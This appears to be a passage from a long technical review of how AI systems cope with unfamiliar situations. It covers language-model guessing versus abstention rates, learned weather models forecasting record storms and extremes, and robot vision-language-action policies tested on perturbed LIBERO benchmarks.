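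A rate of 51% doesn't mean that 51% of a model's answers are wrong. A model that answers every question has a rate of 100% even if it gets only one question wrong. To see what users would experience, we also need to know how many questions the model got right. Artificial Analysis publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and we can combine it with the other published figures to work out the rest. (The row for Claude Opus 5.5 is approximate, because its share of right answers comes from a slightly lower reasoning setting than its net score.)

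| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guessing rate | Wrong answers among all right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66% | 18% | 16% | 53% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |

Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, but about one in four of its answers was wrong, compared with one in 14 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Someone who can't check the answers may well prefer Carbon.

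A low rate can also come from a model that rarely answers. In September 2026 the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model of that size can't have learned many specialised facts, so it must have declined most of the questions. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is more impressive but similarly ambiguous. Argon's net score wasn't among the top three, the third of which was 46, so it can't have answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly. It may have learned fewer facts than Carbon, or it may have declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

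### What abstention costs

When a model stops guessing, it also loses the guesses that would have been right. That loss is small if most of its guesses were wrong, and changes between successive versions of two models suggest that most were.

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, its guessing rate was 88%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer, instead of abstaining, on 88% of the questions it did not answer correctly (The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). The rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 percentage points lower (The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). The newer model answered 55% of questions correctly, compared with 56% for the older model on Artificial Analysis' list. Wrong answers therefore fell from roughly 39% of all questions to 22%, while right answers fell by about one percentage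 point. If the whole change came from abstaining, only about one in 18 of the withheld answers would have been right.

OpenAI's models improved even more. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, whose share of right answers was also four percentage points higher. But neither comparison shows how many right answers a model loses by declining to answer, because a new version may also have learned more facts, and the right answers gained that way would hide the ones lost. A cleaner test would give one model the same questions twice, first allowing it to decline and then requiring an answer. Any extra right answers in the second round would be ones it had lost by declining.

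Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs c points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). That is 50% when c is 1, as in the net score, and 80% when c is 4. Using the figures in the table, Gemini 4 Carbon beats both Claude models once c is more than about 0.5. With c at 4, Carbon would score about 40, Claude Opus 5.5 about −6 and Claude Fable 5.1 about −20. If wrong answers cost nothing, as in many ordinary exams, the order is reversed and guessing always pays. (A model might abstain more often if someone told it about a higher penalty, so these scores only describe its behaviour on this test.)

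The threshold only helps if the model's estimate of its own accuracy is reasonable. Missing cues are easier to handle than misleading ones, because recognition is weak and the output often moves toward a default that developers can make cautious. With a misleading cue, as in the question about Karpathy, the model may estimate that it is very likely to be right, and then even a strict threshold will allow the wrong answer.

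## Weather forecasts of storms stronger than any in the training data

A weather model always returns a complete map of the atmosphere, however unusual the weather, whereas a language model can decline to answer a question about an obscure person. If a storm is stronger than any on record, past data don't show what it will do next. The laws of physics still govern the storm, so a slow method that applies them has a good chance of predicting it correctly.

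The slow method is a conventional forecast, in which a computer divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and solves the equations of motion in many short time steps. It approximates anything smaller than a grid cell, such as a single cloud. The equations hold for a record storm as well as for a weak one, though the approximations may not.

A purely learned model doesn't use these equations. FourCastNet, one of the first accurate ones, takes the values of 20 atmospheric variables at points about 28 km apart and predicts their values six hours ahead. Each output becomes the next input, so 20 steps make a five-day forecast. Each step is fast pattern completion, although the chain of steps resembles a simulation. A recent successor, FourCastNet 3, produces a 15-day forecast in about a minute on one chip, or roughly a second per step.

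FourCastNet's training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that learned models also generally get their starting conditions from physical models. Their average scores now match or beat those of the physical models they depend on, but it is less clear how well they predict extremes.

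### Removing the strongest cyclones

*FourCastNet* (2022) reported that its model could predict the rapid strengthening of a Category 5 hurricane, the highest category, but called for more rigorous tests. The model's training data included decades of strong hurricanes. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained the model without those hurricanes in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025).

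They measured a storm's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, in hectopascals (hPa), with lower pressure meaning a stronger storm. They removed every training sample with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which excluded roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, roughly Category 5. Normal pressure is about 1,013 hPa, so the pressure drop in each test storm was at least 1.7 times as large as in any tropical storm left in the training data.

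The cut removed a quarter of the data, so Sun and colleagues also made a control set by removing a random quarter but keeping all the strong storms. Two more sets each left out strong storms from only one ocean basin. They trained five networks on each of the five sets and ran each network from 51 slightly different starting conditions per storm.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
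|---|---|
| Everything from 1979 to 2015 | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
| Strong storms removed everywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed from the Western Pacific only | All Western Pacific storms strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Strong storms removed from the North Atlantic only | All North Atlantic storms strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |

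The failure could be severe, as with Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Nearly all the forecasts from networks that had trained on strong storms reached Category 5, but about a day late. In all the forecasts from networks without such training, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

The other storms followed the same pattern. If a forecast began a day before the storm crossed 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong storms predicted some strengthening, which slowed sharply near that value. If it began a day after, they predicted weakening. Yet they did as well as the other networks on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms, so the usual scores did not reveal the problem.

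Part of the failure may come from how the researchers removed the storms. Training compares a forecast with the next two time steps, so removing a strong state also meant removing the two steps before it. The remaining data included storms close to 988 hPa that levelled off or weakened, but none that were about to strengthen past it. The model may therefore have learned to treat a pressure near 988 hPa as a sign that a storm had peaked, which would mislead it on stronger storms. Historical records have a milder version of this problem, because the strongest storm on record must also have weakened afterwards.

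### Why strong storms elsewhere help

The training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released as water vapour condenses. Low pressure usually comes with strong wind in the tropics, but the link is much looser elsewhere, so the training data contained no examples of the combination of pressure and wind found in tropical cyclones with pressures that low.

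Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean do supply that combination. The Western Pacific is the harder test because it accounts for about half of the removed storms, compared with only 9% for the North Atlantic. On three of the 13 Western Pacific test storms, networks trained without that basin's strong storms did about as well as networks trained on all the data. Sun and colleagues think the remaining shortfall may be due to the smaller number of strong storms in training.

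Transfer between oceans wasn't guaranteed, because the inputs implicitly reveal where each storm is, so a network could have learned separate rules for each basin. The result resembles the coverage that Chang and colleagues defined for lookup tables. If Atlantic and Pacific storms behave alike, a network can learn from a strong storm in one ocean what would happen in the other. When the researchers removed strong tropical storms everywhere, no equivalent examples remained in the data.

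Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. In a real cyclone, the inward push from the pressure difference roughly balances the outward effects of the storm's rotation and the Earth's. The networks' forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong storms. The better forecasts therefore didn't come from better physics, and making a network obey this law might not help it forecast unseen storms.

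The researchers tested only FourCastNet because newer models take much more computing power to train. They expect other models that learn in the same way to have the same weakness, but nobody has repeated the experiment on any of them.

### Dubai's record rainfall

In April 2024 a storm brought some places near Dubai more rain in 12 hours than the city usually gets in a year. Average rainfall over a 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm in the training data for that area. Two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 mm.

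*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) considers two explanations for the good forecasts. One is extrapolation, in which a model predicts an unprecedented event from weaker ones in the same place. The other is translocation, in which it applies a pattern learned from events of the same kind elsewhere that were at least as strong. Dubai's storm was a type common outside the tropics, and the training data contained many such storms with more rain, up to 126 mm in 12 hours.

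To tell the explanations apart, the researchers trained GraphCast further on altered data in which similar storms outside the Dubai area never produced more than 30 mm in 12 hours. They left Dubai's data unchanged, so if the model had extrapolated from that data, its rainfall forecast should have stayed about the same. Instead, it dropped to slightly above 30 mm. GraphCast still predicted the storm's winds and pressure pattern correctly, and its accuracy around the world hardly changed.

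This is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns about rain in one place to others. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate, because the altered data replaced the strong examples with false ones in which storms like Dubai's produce at most 30 mm. Even a model that could extrapolate might have learned that limit. Removing the storms and retraining from scratch would be a cleaner test, but it was too expensive.

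GraphCast also underestimated storms within the range of its training data. The five wettest storms of this type between 2020 and 2023 produced 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, but its five-day forecasts gave only 30 to 60 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this underestimate to smoothing. Learned models tend to blur small features, and the heaviest rain falls over small areas. FuXi predicted about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. The storm was equally unprecedented for both forecasts, so blurring probably explains most of FuXi's error.

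### Record heat, cold and wind

Dubai was a single event, but Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked at every place on land outside Antarctica where temperature or wind in 2020 broke the 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can account for many of these because it covers many grid cells.

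Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, a high-resolution physical forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The learned models did better on most ordinary weather, but HRES did better on all three kinds of record at nearly every lead time. The learned models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the previous record. The researchers compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

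Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, dispute that interpretation. The three learned models each give a single forecast and are trained to predict roughly the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the best available information gives tomorrow's temperature a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 38°C. The temperature exceeds the record on about 16% of such days and averages 41°C on those days, so the forecast is on average 3 degrees too low. On days above 42°C, it is on average 4.7 degrees too low. The error grows with the margin by which the temperature exceeds the record, even though no better single forecast was possible.

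Growing errors therefore don't prove there is a cap, but this argument doesn't explain why HRES did better. A single simulation with the same information would be too warm on some days and too cool on others, so its forecasts for these days would also average 38°C. To come closer to the records, HRES would need better information, a tendency to run warm or a more favourable standard of comparison.

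The choice of reference data affected which model did better on heat and cold records. Zhang and colleagues mainly scored the learned models against ERA5, and HRES against ECMWF's estimates of the weather at the start of each forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored both kinds of model against the same reference for two-day forecasts of the 2020 heat and cold records. The learned models had smaller errors when that reference was ERA5, and HRES had smaller errors when it was ECMWF's estimates. HRES kept its advantage on observed wind records with either reference.

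Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts that gives a probability for each outcome. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of them with ECMWF's physical ensemble for 2022, using a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. For forecasts two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better on heat records and 34% to 41% better on cold records. Three were also better on wind, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse.

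*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for heat with ECMWF's estimates as the reference. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for two learned ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%, so most of its misses came from errors that are fairly easy to correct. The learned ensembles still had better overall scores after this correction.

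There is little evidence about records broken by a very large margin. Van Velthoven and colleagues had only 28 cases, counting each grid cell and time separately, in which heat exceeded the old record by more than two standard deviations of local yearly extremes. In forecasts of these cases two days ahead, WeatherNext 2, one of the best learned ensembles, had an error 18% larger than the physical ensemble's. WeatherNext 2 still scored better overall, mainly because the physical ensemble predicted such extreme heat about eight times too often.

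None of these results contradicts the cyclone experiment. Weather that breaks a local record can resemble weather that a model has learned from elsewhere, so a good forecast of it may come from translocation.

### A test on 178 recent cyclones

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, October 2026) compares three learned ensemble models with ECMWF's physical ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, best predicted where the storms would go. The table includes only storms that each ensemble predicted often enough to score.

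| Learned model | Years | Storms scored | Storms on which it beat the physical ensemble on location |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 2021–2023 | 106 | 68% |
| FourCastNet 3 | 2021–2023 | 106 | 58% |
| GenCast, operational version | 2025 | 41 | 78% |
| FGN | 2025 | 41 | about 90% |

In 2025, FGN and GenCast also placed the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately. Their advantage on a combined score for wind, pressure and related variables was larger around cyclones than globally.

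FGN and GenCast still underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The learned ensembles also had too little spread, so the actual wind fell outside their range too often. They did reproduce the link between low pressure and strong wind, with a correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data.

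Chalumeau and colleagues chose cyclones that reached at least Category 1 in years after each model's training ended. They did not select for storms stronger than any in the training data, and most were of a familiar kind. A cyclone's path also depends mainly on large-scale winds, which aren't rare even when the storm is. FourCastNet had predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well without strong storms in its training data as with them, so the better tracking in 2025 is little evidence of whether models can extrapolate to stronger storms.

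The training data may partly explain why the forecast peak winds were too weak. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, and forecast strengths stayed close to ERA5's range even after developers trained FGN and operational GenCast further on ECMWF's data. Better records of past storms seem to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, which was also trained on a global database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were on average as accurate as those leading operational models made at least a day later.

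### Supplying the missing storms

Developers can give rare storms more weight in training, but this doesn't help if the data contain no such storms. One alternative is to create them artificially. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from an ordinary hurricane and search for small changes to the surrounding weather that would make it much worse. They use NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that solves the main equations of motion and adds corrections from a learned network. With it, they can calculate how each initial change affects the storm two days later, then improve the changes over 1,000 rounds.

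Hurricane Fiona moved north to Canada in 2022. In the altered forecast, it turned west towards the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast and 940 hPa for Sandy. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced anything close. But the model's grid is too coarse to show a hurricane's core, and the method doesn't estimate how likely such a storm is. Hakim and Agrawal suggest using these storms as training data, but they don't test whether this improves forecasts.

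Learned models may also be able to generate extremes. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a rainfall model trained without the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. Given the initial rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm, StormGen generated many storms beyond the boundary of its training data. The result is promising, but a forecasting model has to predict an extreme storm without such an instruction.

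Physical simulations can supply far more extremes than the historical record. Zhang and colleagues cite the cyclone experiment as a sign that adding simulated extremes to the training data would work, because FourCastNet did much better when its training data included strong storms. But those storms came from the historical record, and simulated storms may differ from real ones in important ways. Running simulations until a rare storm appears is also slow. Sun and colleagues suggest using quick learned forecasts to decide which simulations are heading towards an extreme and are worth continuing. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) pairs a learned model with a physical climate model for this kind of search.

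In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies and listed training on simulations of warmer climates among the largely untested remedies.

### Combining learned and physical models

Hybrid forecasts have much more evidence behind them, and they make sense because learned and physical models often make different errors. In December 2022 a cold front crossed the US High Plains, and the temperature dropped by 13.8°C in ten seconds. Messori and colleagues report that, three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's arrival better than operational physical models but did not predict such a sharp drop in temperature. One possible explanation is that the learned models had learned how fast such fronts usually move, which helped them predict this front's timing but not its intensity.

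A hybrid can therefore take the large-scale weather from a learned model and the details from a physical one. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, researchers ran a regional physical model inside a global forecast. The regional model could give useful predictions of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead when the global forecast came from Pangu-Weather, compared with three days when it came from a conventional model. In another study, steering a Canadian physical model towards GraphCast's large-scale forecast improved the physical model's accuracy and kept its fine detail.

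The largest group of hybrids runs a physical model first and then uses a learned model to correct its output. These corrections have improved forecasts of heavy rain, gusts, snow and cyclone strength. But the weather can differ from anything in the learned model's training data, and Messori and colleagues caution that hybrids may also lose skill in extreme or atypical weather.

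## Robot policies in rearranged scenes and on new tasks

A robot's movements change what its cameras show next, so one small error can lead to a less familiar situation, where another error is more likely. For example, if a robot reaches slightly to the left of a cup, its next image shows the gripper beside the cup, which may not resemble anything in its training examples.

### From camera images to movements

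A vision-language-action model is a neural network that controls a robot. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup. The network receives a camera image, the robot's current state (such as the position of its arm) and a written instruction. It returns a short sequence of future actions, called a chunk. Each action usually specifies how far to move the gripper, how far to turn it and whether to open or close it. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, and the network then produces the next one from new images.

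A policy maps observations to actions. It produces actions quickly, even when it starts each chunk of actions as random numbers and refines it over several passes, as many recent models do.

Most of these models begin as networks trained on images and text. Developers then train them by imitation, adjusting the weights until the outputs match the movements in recorded demonstrations.

The standard test is LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from 2023 in which a one-armed robot does household tasks on a tabletop, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. It has 40 tasks in four groups of ten, which emphasise spatial relations, objects, goals and long sequences of steps. In a full evaluation, the robot usually attempts each task 50 times.

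By 2025 many models succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on LIBERO. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the benchmark tests models on the same tasks they trained on, with identical instructions, objects and goals. The objects also start almost exactly where they stood in the demonstrations, so a robot could score well by replaying a demonstrated movement without locating the objects.

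### Replaying a demonstrated movement

LIBERO-PRO changes one part of a task at a time. It can move the objects, restyle them, reword the instruction, alter the background or substitute a different task. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA and two models from Physical Intelligence, π0 and its successor π0.5. Rewording the instruction or restyling the objects did fairly little harm to π0.5's performance. When the objects moved or the task changed, the performance of all three models nearly collapsed, and some scores fell to zero.

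A robot that moves at random almost never completes a task, so a score near zero could mean that a cue was either missing or misleading. The robot's movements can show which. When the researchers replaced the salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, it closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx". The scene was a misleading cue that triggered a complete movement unsuited to the changed situation.

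OpenVLA and π0 failed every time once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4. Combining familiar steps was also difficult. One model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given both tasks in a single instruction.

### Seven kinds of disturbance

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models while varying seven factors: the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, image noise and the layout of the objects. Changes to the viewpoint and starting pose lowered success rates the most, in some cases from about 95% to below 30%. π0's success rate fell from 94% to 16% with a different viewpoint and to 7% with a different starting pose.

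A policy that has learned to move the arm a certain way when a bowl appears at a certain place in the image will reach for the wrong spot if the camera moves or the arm starts from a different position. A second camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the gripper. With a changed viewpoint, OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 60% of attempts with a wrist camera and 17% without one.

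Changes of wording seemed less harmful, partly because the instruction had little effect on what the models did. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the object tasks and much worse only on the long ones. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the demonstrations showed the robot fetching the alphabet soup, success dropped nearly to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

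Imitation learning can easily produce a model that ignores its instructions. If a scene always appears with the same task in the demonstrations, the model can match every one of them from the scene alone. High scores on reworded instructions are therefore weak evidence that a model understands language, unless it also acts differently when instructed to do a different task in the same scene.

### Much higher scores in 2026

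Fei and colleagues built a benchmark of 10,030 disturbed tasks from these experiments. Robots trained only on ordinary LIBERO now do much better on this benchmark. The best model in the 2025 study, OpenVLA-OFT, scored 69.6%. In July 2026, the *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reported a score of 89.6%, which is about two-thirds fewer failures. The table also includes ABot-M0, which Ma, Chen and colleagues trained with a 4-billion-parameter language model in *RoboSeed* (2026).

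| Disturbance | π0 (2025) | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | ABot-M0 (2026) | iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 14% | 56% | 66% | 85% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6% | 32% | 61% | 86% |
| Reworded instruction | 59% | 80% | 84% | 85% |
| Lighting | 85% | 89% | 95% | 98% |
| Background | 81% | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| Image noise | 79% | 76% | 90% | 92% |
| Object layout | 69% | 74% | 79% | 91% |
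| All tasks | 54% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

Lighting and background are now fairly easy, but viewpoint and starting pose are still hard for many models. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0% on ordinary LIBERO and 82.5% on LIBERO-Plus, and names the same two factors as weaknesses. Other models have different weak points. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% with altered starting poses but only 60.9% with altered viewpoints and 58.4% with altered layouts. (With the benchmark's usual mix of tasks, its scores on the separate factors could average at most about 83%, so its stated total of 87.8% is hard to interpret.)

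Larger disturbances still cause many more failures. The model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) scored 69.2% overall, with success rates of 80.4% at the easiest of five difficulty levels and 53.3% at the hardest. Fei and colleagues set these levels by how often four earlier models succeeded, so the levels partly reflect those models' weaknesses.

Training on disturbed scenes works well for altered viewpoints. It raised the score of the model in *ZimaBlue* (2026) on these from 58.1% to 95.4%, and OpenVLA-OFT had made a similar gain in the 2025 study. Altered starting poses remained harder. OpenVLA-OFT rose only from 22% to 30%, and the model in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) still had its lowest score, 71.0%, on starting poses after training on disturbed scenes. Such training is useful in practice, but it makes the disturbances familiar, so the scores no longer measure how a robot copes with something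 new.

Another remedy is to show the model a demonstration of the task while it works. *StellaVLA* (2026), which does this, scored 23.5 points higher than a comparable model on altered viewpoints, but only 0.1 points higher on altered layouts. A demonstration from a different layout shows the correct steps, but the objects are not where the robot will find them.

High scores on LIBERO-Plus don't guarantee robustness to other disturbances. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 disturbances, including blocked camera views, delayed commands and faulty position sensors. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. π0.5 scores about 86% on LIBERO-Plus but only 63% under these disturbances.

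Some of these declines were sudden, so a test at one level of severity can miss a failure at the next. With mild motion blur, π0.5 kept 67% of its usual success rate, but with strong blur it kept only 0.5%. OpenVLA-OFT lost almost all of its success when competing content was added to the instruction, even at the mildest level, although it coped fairly well with other changes in wording.

Moved objects and new tasks also remain difficult for robot policies. On LIBERO-PRO, the model in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) scored 93% with reworded instructions but only 18% when objects were moved and 21% when the task changed.

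### A model that reasons before each movement

In November 2026, Tang, Zhang and colleagues tried a slow method in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*. They started with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters that can read images and reason in writing. Before each movement, the model takes in the camera images, writes out its reasoning and gives the next position for the gripper. Ordinary control software then moves the arm there. The earlier images and reasoning stay in the model's context, so it can detect a failed grasp and try again.

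The researchers used no demonstrations. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which it practises the tasks in simulation and learns from the results. It made eight attempts from the same starting state, and each attempt earned a reward R of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training signal for an attempt was

A = (R − average R of the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group).

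If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a success gets a signal of about +1.7 and a failure about −0.6. Training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and that of the failures less likely. If all eight fail, there is no success to compare them with, so the model can't learn from a task it never completes. Tang and colleagues therefore began with three groups of LIBERO tasks on which the model succeeded about 2% of the time, and added the long tasks once it had improved.

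Training raised its success rate on ordinary LIBERO from 1.6% to 74.4%. The table compares it with π0.5, which was trained on demonstrations of every LIBERO task.

| Test | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 85.7% | 62.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO, reworded instruction | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| LIBERO-PRO, restyled objects | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects in swapped positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
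| LIBERO-PRO, new task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |

When the demonstrated movement is still roughly right, π0.5 is clearly better. Restyling the objects lowers its score by only one point, compared with 14 for the reasoning model. But when a different movement is needed, π0.5 usually fails, while the reasoning model loses only about 17 points. Tang and colleagues took the π0.5 results from earlier work instead of running the model themselves. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.3% for π0.5 on new tasks instead of 0.75%, a trivial difference compared with a gap of more than 56 points.

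Some of the reasoning model's skill carried over to other robots. After further practice on two simulated tasks with a two-armed robot, it completed 18 of 30 trials of similar tasks on a real robot it had never controlled. The untrained model completed none. But it still failed at most longer tasks. On RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, the trained model succeeded in 21 of 540 attempts, and 15 of those successes were on the two tasks it had practised. In more than two-thirds of the attempts, it ran out of context before it finished.

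### How much the reasoning matters

Tang and colleagues also ran the model at low reasoning effort on ordinary LIBERO. It wrote about 860 tokens of reasoning per movement instead of 3,230, and its success rate fell from 74.4% to 21.9%, and from 53.2% to 2.5% on the long tasks.

This shows that the model depends heavily on its reasoning, but it trained only at high effort, so short reasoning was itself unfamiliar. The model also isn't answering fast when it writes 860 tokens before each movement. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison on LIBERO-PRO, so we don't know whether reasoning matters more when the task is new.

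The first objection doesn't apply to GPT-6 Astra, because Tang and colleagues tested it without this robot training. It scored 49.3% on ordinary LIBERO at medium effort and 80.6% at maximum effort. Longer reasoning can therefore help a lot in a model that hasn't been specialised for one effort setting.

Before its robot training, the smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded only 1.6% of the time, even though it reasoned at high effort. It could presumably work out what an instruction like "put the bowl on the stove" required, but it couldn't turn this into accurate movements.

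A study from NVIDIA gives a cleaner comparison. Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, trained three versions of one model on the same demonstrations:

- The first learned only the movements and scored 67.6% on LIBERO-Plus.
- The second also learned to describe the scene and write a plan, which it did before each chunk of movements. It scored 73.5%.
- The third trained on the same descriptions and plans, but the part that produces movements could never read them. It could therefore skip the writing when it controlled the robot, and it scored 72.9%.

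Nearly all the gain in this study came from learning to write the reasoning, rather than from reading it before moving. The third version is fast and keeps most of the slow policy's gain. But that gain was only about five points, and Lu and colleagues used short descriptions and plans. Their result doesn't show that the 27-billion-parameter model could skip its much longer reasoning, which includes working out the next gripper position.

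### Reinforcement learning and model size

The reasoning model also differs from π0.5 in training and size. It learned by reinforcement instead of imitation, and it is roughly seven times as large.

Reinforcement learning alone does not make a fast policy robust. RIPT-VLA, a model in the 2025 study that was trained with reinforcement learning, scored 68.4% on LIBERO-Plus, slightly less than OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6%. In *VLA-Thinker* (2026), a model that reasons about images scored highest on ordinary LIBERO, at 97.5%, when its developers combined imitation of reasoning examples with reinforcement learning. OpenVLA-OFT scored 91.0%. The two models differ in both reasoning and training, so we can't tell from these scores how much each contributed.

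Model size doesn't explain the difference well either. Ma and colleagues trained ABot-M0 with language models of several sizes on another set of simulated tasks. Success rose from 80.6% with 0.8 billion parameters to 85.5% with 4 billion, then fell to 83.8% with 9 billion. They trained each size only once, so the drop may be due to chance, but the results show no sign that size alone would improve success much. None of those models had close to 27 billion parameters, though.

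Guo and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a robot can handle new tasks without written reasoning or reinforcement learning. Their system, VPP2, learns by imitation but starts from a video model with 14 billion parameters. It predicts a compressed version of the next few seconds of video in a single pass, then computes movements that would produce it. On LIBERO-PRO, it succeeded in 47.8% of attempts at new tasks and 42.3% of attempts with moved objects, not far below the reasoning model.

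VPP2 is a borderline case of fast answering. It simulates what will happen before it acts, which makes it slow in the sense used here, but it simulates only one future and takes a fraction of a second.

Guo and colleagues credit training the video model on clips of complete actions with detailed captions, so that each description matched one visible course of events. With fixed-length clips instead, the model's videos followed the instruction in 42% of robot examples, compared with 90% for the full method. The full method plausibly keeps the model from ignoring instructions, because the model can't predict the video well without using the caption.

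On a real two-armed robot, VPP2 succeeded in 58.5% of attempts at tasks it hadn't been specifically trained on, compared with 40.0% for π0.5 and 20.5% for Fast-WAM. All three policies had trained on the same robot data. Size doesn't account for VPP2's advantage, since Fast-WAM is built on a video model of the same size as VPP2's.

It is still unclear how much each cause contributed to the reasoning model's 57.4% on new tasks. To find out, researchers could train the same 27-billion-parameter model by imitation and by reinforcement learning, with and without reasoning, and test all four versions on LIBERO-PRO.

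### The cost of thinking before moving

At high effort, the reasoning model running on a single GB300, a powerful data-centre chip, spends an average of about 4.3 seconds reasoning before each movement, and in a few cases more than half a minute. At low effort, the average is 1.1 seconds. An attempt at a task in training took about 20 movements, so at high effort it would involve almost a minute and a half of reasoning.

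Based on the speeds that Tang and colleagues report, the same amount of reasoning would take longer on cheaper hardware, about 15 seconds on a high-end gaming card and a minute on a laptop. All these speeds are for a compressed version of the model, which is less accurate and tends to reason for longer, but the success rates are for the full version.

VPP2, by comparison, needs about 0.22 seconds to produce two seconds of movement, so it can plan the next chunk well before the current one ends.

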